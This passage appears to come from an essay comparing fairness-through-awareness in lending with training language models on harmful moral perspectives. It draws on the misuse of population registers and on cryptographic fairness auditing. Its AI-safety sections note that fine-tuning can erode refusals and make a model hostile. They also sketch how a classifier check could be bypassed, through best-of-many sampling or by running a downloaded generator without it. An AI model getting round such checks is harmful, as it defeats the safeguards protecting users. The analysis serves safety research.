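The closest match in the fairness case is the bank's file, which still has a race column after the decision. Anyone who gains control of the file can use that column for another purpose. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten cases in which population records contributed to major human rights abuses, or in which statistical officials tried to extend such records when abuse was very likely.

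The Netherlands completed a comprehensive population register before the German occupation. Its director promoted it as an aid to local administration and social research. By early 1941 his successor at the registration office, J. L. Lentz, had adapted it to create special registers of Jews and Roma, which helped the occupiers find people for deportation. Of the Jews living in the Netherlands, 73% died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many of the refugees had avoided registration.

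The organisers of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda used a register that classified everyone by ethnicity. In the United States, the Census Bureau used the race question from its 1940 census to map how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and it helped the army intern them. Legal promises of confidentiality gave little protection because wartime legislation set them aside.

This similarity counts against awareness, and it reflects a concern within fairness research. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* argues that collecting more data in the name of fairness can create or worsen harm to marginalised people.

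The harms differ, however. A register gave persecutors the addresses of particular people, which they could not easily have found otherwise. Supremacist arguments are easy to find without a language model, so a model that has learned them gives a malicious person less that is new. Unlike a pamphlet, though, it could write new propaganda to suit each reader.

After the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register. Seltzer and Anderson describe not collecting such data as "the ultimate safeguard", but report two objections. Statisticians can't always foresee which facts persecutors will use, and advocates for some vulnerable groups want the data because it helps redress discrimination. Developers who filter out harmful perspectives face similar problems. They can't foresee every movement that will matter, and the people a movement targets may need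 a system that can recognise it.

### Who decides what is harmful

Employment law names the groups it protects, and an auditor can measure unequal treatment, for example as a gap in interview rates. There is no agreed list of harmful moral views. Nearly everyone would include racial supremacism, but people disagree about what else is seriously wrong. Many people on each side of the abortion debate believe the other side's position is gravely wrong, and could put it on the list.

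The categories used in fairness are less settled than they look. In one of Lamba and colleagues' models, the protected attribute was being old for one's school grade. Seltzer and Anderson note that persecutors have sometimes singled out people for living in cities or for being able to read. Recording a category can also make it more rigid. "Hutu" and "Tutsi" were somewhat loose terms until the colonial register in Rwanda helped to fix each person as one or the other. Labelling thousands of documents for harmful perspectives and training a model on them could similarly make a disputed moral judgement more rigid.

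Disagreement about which views are harmful is a bigger problem for some methods than for others. A model can learn to predict both sides of the abortion debate without anyone deciding which side is harmful. Filtering, labelling and training a model to reject a view all require that decision. Disagreement is therefore a reason to let a model learn about many views but train it to reject only those that are clearly wrong, which gives some support to the argument for awareness.

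Researchers can partly make up for the missing measure. A perspective that ranks people by race should affect decisions about people, and researchers can use matched résumés like those of Karvonen and Marks to check whether it does. The target in that test is equal treatment. Other perspectives have no comparable target. When a model writes about political violence, for example, an auditor has no baseline for judging how much sympathy for the attackers is too much.

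### Knowing a view and having a reason to reject it

Dwork and colleagues' framework works with any similarity metric supplied, even a racist one, and they describe it as "agnostic" about whether the metric is correct. Knowledge of a moral perspective is neutral in the same way. A recruiter for a supremacist movement and a moderator who removes its posts both need to predict which grievance will attract a lonely teenager. They may understand the movement equally well but want different things. Improving a model's grasp of supremacism does not by itself give the model any reason to reject it.

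Leahy and Biderman expected that learning about unethical ideologies would help a system oppose them. That is reasonable if the system already tends to oppose them, but that tendency has to come from something other than learning about them.

This point applies to both cases, so it does not damage the analogy. Fairness researchers never claimed that having the race column was enough to make a bank fair. But the point does expose a weakness in the argument's fourth step, which says that a model can "recognise and reject" a perspective it has learned. Fairness research supports the claim about recognising, but rejecting the perspective also requires a standard that someone must supply.

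The cases differ in where that standard is kept. Dwork and colleagues' metric is public and separate from the lender's model, so retraining the model doesn't change it. A language model's tendency to refuse supremacist requests comes from post-training and is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of supremacism, so further training can erode it. GradShield's filter failed for this reason when its reference model had been trained on harmful data. A written policy that people use to test the model from outside is closer to the metric, and it stays the same when the model changes.

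### From modelling to adopting

The lending example contains a version of the risk that a model will adopt a perspective by learning it. A bank that includes the group column and uses the model as fitted ends up with a wider gap in approvals than one that hides the column. Awareness does better only after the bank averages out the effect of group.

Li and colleagues' models trained on 4chan posts followed the same pattern. They were more toxic than the clean models before steering or DPO and less toxic afterwards. In both cases, adding the information made things worse until someone used it to make a correction. This is probably the closest match in the comparison, though it concerns toxic language rather than a moral perspective.

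The bank's correction is more secure than inoculation prompting. Once the bank replaces each applicant's group with the population average, the group effect cannot return unless someone changes the formula. Inoculation prompting leaves the behaviour in the model, and prompts that resemble the training instruction can revive it. A language model can also adopt a harmful persona without anyone intending it, as when fine-tuning on flawed code makes it hostile. A bank's model may likewise become discriminatory by accident, but only in the decisions it was built to make, whereas a persona can affect a language model's answers on almost any subject.

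The history of population registers includes a similar slide among people. Seltzer and Anderson examined why statistical officials took part in abuses, and found that in the twentieth-century cases ideology seemed to matter less than professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism. Several of the officials were respected specialists who saw a chance to extend their systems, and they did not have to believe in an ideology to serve it. An audit of a language model should likewise examine what the model does as well as the views it states, because a model can disadvantage applicants by race without mentioning race in its written reasoning.

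### Dividing the knowledge

Fairness researchers have tried to reduce the risk of misuse by splitting knowledge between parties. Dwork and colleagues use the example of an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, which a credit card company then used to choose which card to show each visitor. In their framework, a trusted data owner holds the personal information and assigns people to categories under the fairness condition, and the company sees only the category. They prove that if the assignment meets the condition, any decision the company bases on the category alone also meets it.

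A trusted party is also a weak point. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, note that people have to reveal their race to that party, that hackers may steal the records, and that the bank has to disclose a model it would rather keep secret. Their alternative lets a bank and a regulator check a model together without either learning anyone's race.

The method splits each answer into two numbers. Suppose the answer is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else, and that the arithmetic starts again from 0 after 99. An applicant from B picks a random number, say 37, and sends it to the regulator. The applicant then sends the bank 1 − 37, which becomes 64. Neither the bank nor the regulator can work out the answer from its own number. Two more applicants, with answers 0 and 1, pick 82 and 5, so the bank receives 18 and 96. The bank's three numbers add up to 178, which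 becomes 78, and the regulator's add up to 124, which becomes 24. Together these make 102, which becomes 2, the number of applicants from B. If these three are the applicants the bank approved, the bank and the regulator have counted the approvals from B without learning who belongs to it.

The full method uses much larger numbers and more elaborate joint calculations. It lets the two parties certify that a model meets a fairness condition, train one that does, and verify a later decision. On five real datasets, certification took less than a second on a laptop, and training took between 1 and 111 minutes. Accuracy stayed within 4% of a standard method using unencrypted data. But on a reoffending dataset with seven protected attributes, strict conditions pushed the model towards giving everyone a negative prediction.

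The protection fails if the bank and the regulator collude, because adding the two numbers together reveals the applicant's race. A dishonest bank could also have one model certified and then use another. The regulator keeps a digital fingerprint of the certified model so that an applicant can have a decision checked, but the switch goes undetected unless somebody challenges a decision on which the two models differ.

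The counterpart in AI is a pair of models. A generator trained on filtered text writes the answers, and a separate classifier that has learned about harmful perspectives checks them. The classifier returns only a score, so a user can't get it to write harmful text. A company can keep the classifier on its own servers and update it when a new code word appears. There is some evidence that this could work, since Longpre and colleagues' heavily filtered models still detected most kinds of toxic text after fine-tuning on labelled examples. But neither they nor Li and colleagues compared a filtered generator and informed classifier with a single informed model.

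This division is much looser than the cryptographic one. The generator will still learn some of the perspective from traces left in the filtered text. Someone with unrestricted access to the classifier could have the generator write a hundred drafts and keep the one the classifier scores as most supremacist. If the company releases the generator for download, users can run it without the classifier.

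The two parts may also fail on the same cases. Suppose 1% of the generator's replies to hostile prompts contain something supremacist, and the classifier misses 10% of those. If it missed every kind equally often, 0.1% of replies would get through. But an ignorant generator is most likely to repeat coded phrases it can't recognize, and a classifier trained mostly on slurs will miss those. If all the generator's failures were of that kind, nearly the whole 1% could get through.

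Ignorance is also a bigger drawback for an assistant than for a lending model, which never has to explain racism. A history teacher may ask an assistant how Nazi propaganda persuaded people, and a moderator may want help responding to it. A generator with too little knowledge of the subject will answer badly, and the classifier can block the answer but can't improve it.

### Why technical instructions are different

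The argument for awareness applies only weakly to hazardous technical instructions, such as procedures for making a biological weapon. *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtering can remove this knowledge, and a model does not need it to refuse requests for such instructions.

Withholding a population register can protect people because persecutors need the names and addresses in it and would find them slow to reconstruct. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory protocol, but not to contempt for a racial group. Some documents contain both kinds of material, such as a manifesto that defends racial violence and then explains how to build a bomb. A developer could delete the instructions and keep the argument, with a label.

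The table sets out how each feature of the fairness case carries over to harmful moral perspectives.

| Feature of the fairness case | Does it carry over? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information survives deletion | Mostly, unless a pretraining filter is very thorough; much less for technical instructions | Personas inferred from harmless facts; gaps in toxicity filters; *Deep Ignorance* as the contrary case |
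| Correction needs the deleted variable | Partly; more for detecting harm than for teaching good conduct | Filtered models detected toxicity less well, but good examples alone repaired misaligned ones |
| The attribute is harmless in itself | No; the race column corresponds better to a label than to a harmful document | Conceptual; results of labelled training are consistent with it |
| The decision-maker can withhold the attribute | Only while the developer controls access to the model | Prompts, fine-tuning and steering can bring behaviour back |
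| Others can misuse what someone has recorded | Yes, and it counts against awareness | Seltzer and Anderson on registers; steering towards harmful traits |
| Groups are listed and gaps are measurable | Partly; best for views that affect how a model treats people | Matched résumés; no agreed list of perspectives |
| Correction needs an outside standard | Yes, but a model's own standard sits in the same weights as its knowledge | Dwork and colleagues on the metric; the failure of GradShield after harmful training |
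| Awareness without correction can make things worse | Yes | The lending example; untreated models trained on 4chan |
| Separate parties can divide the knowledge | In outline, without the cryptographic guarantee | Kilbertus and colleagues for lending; no direct test for language models |
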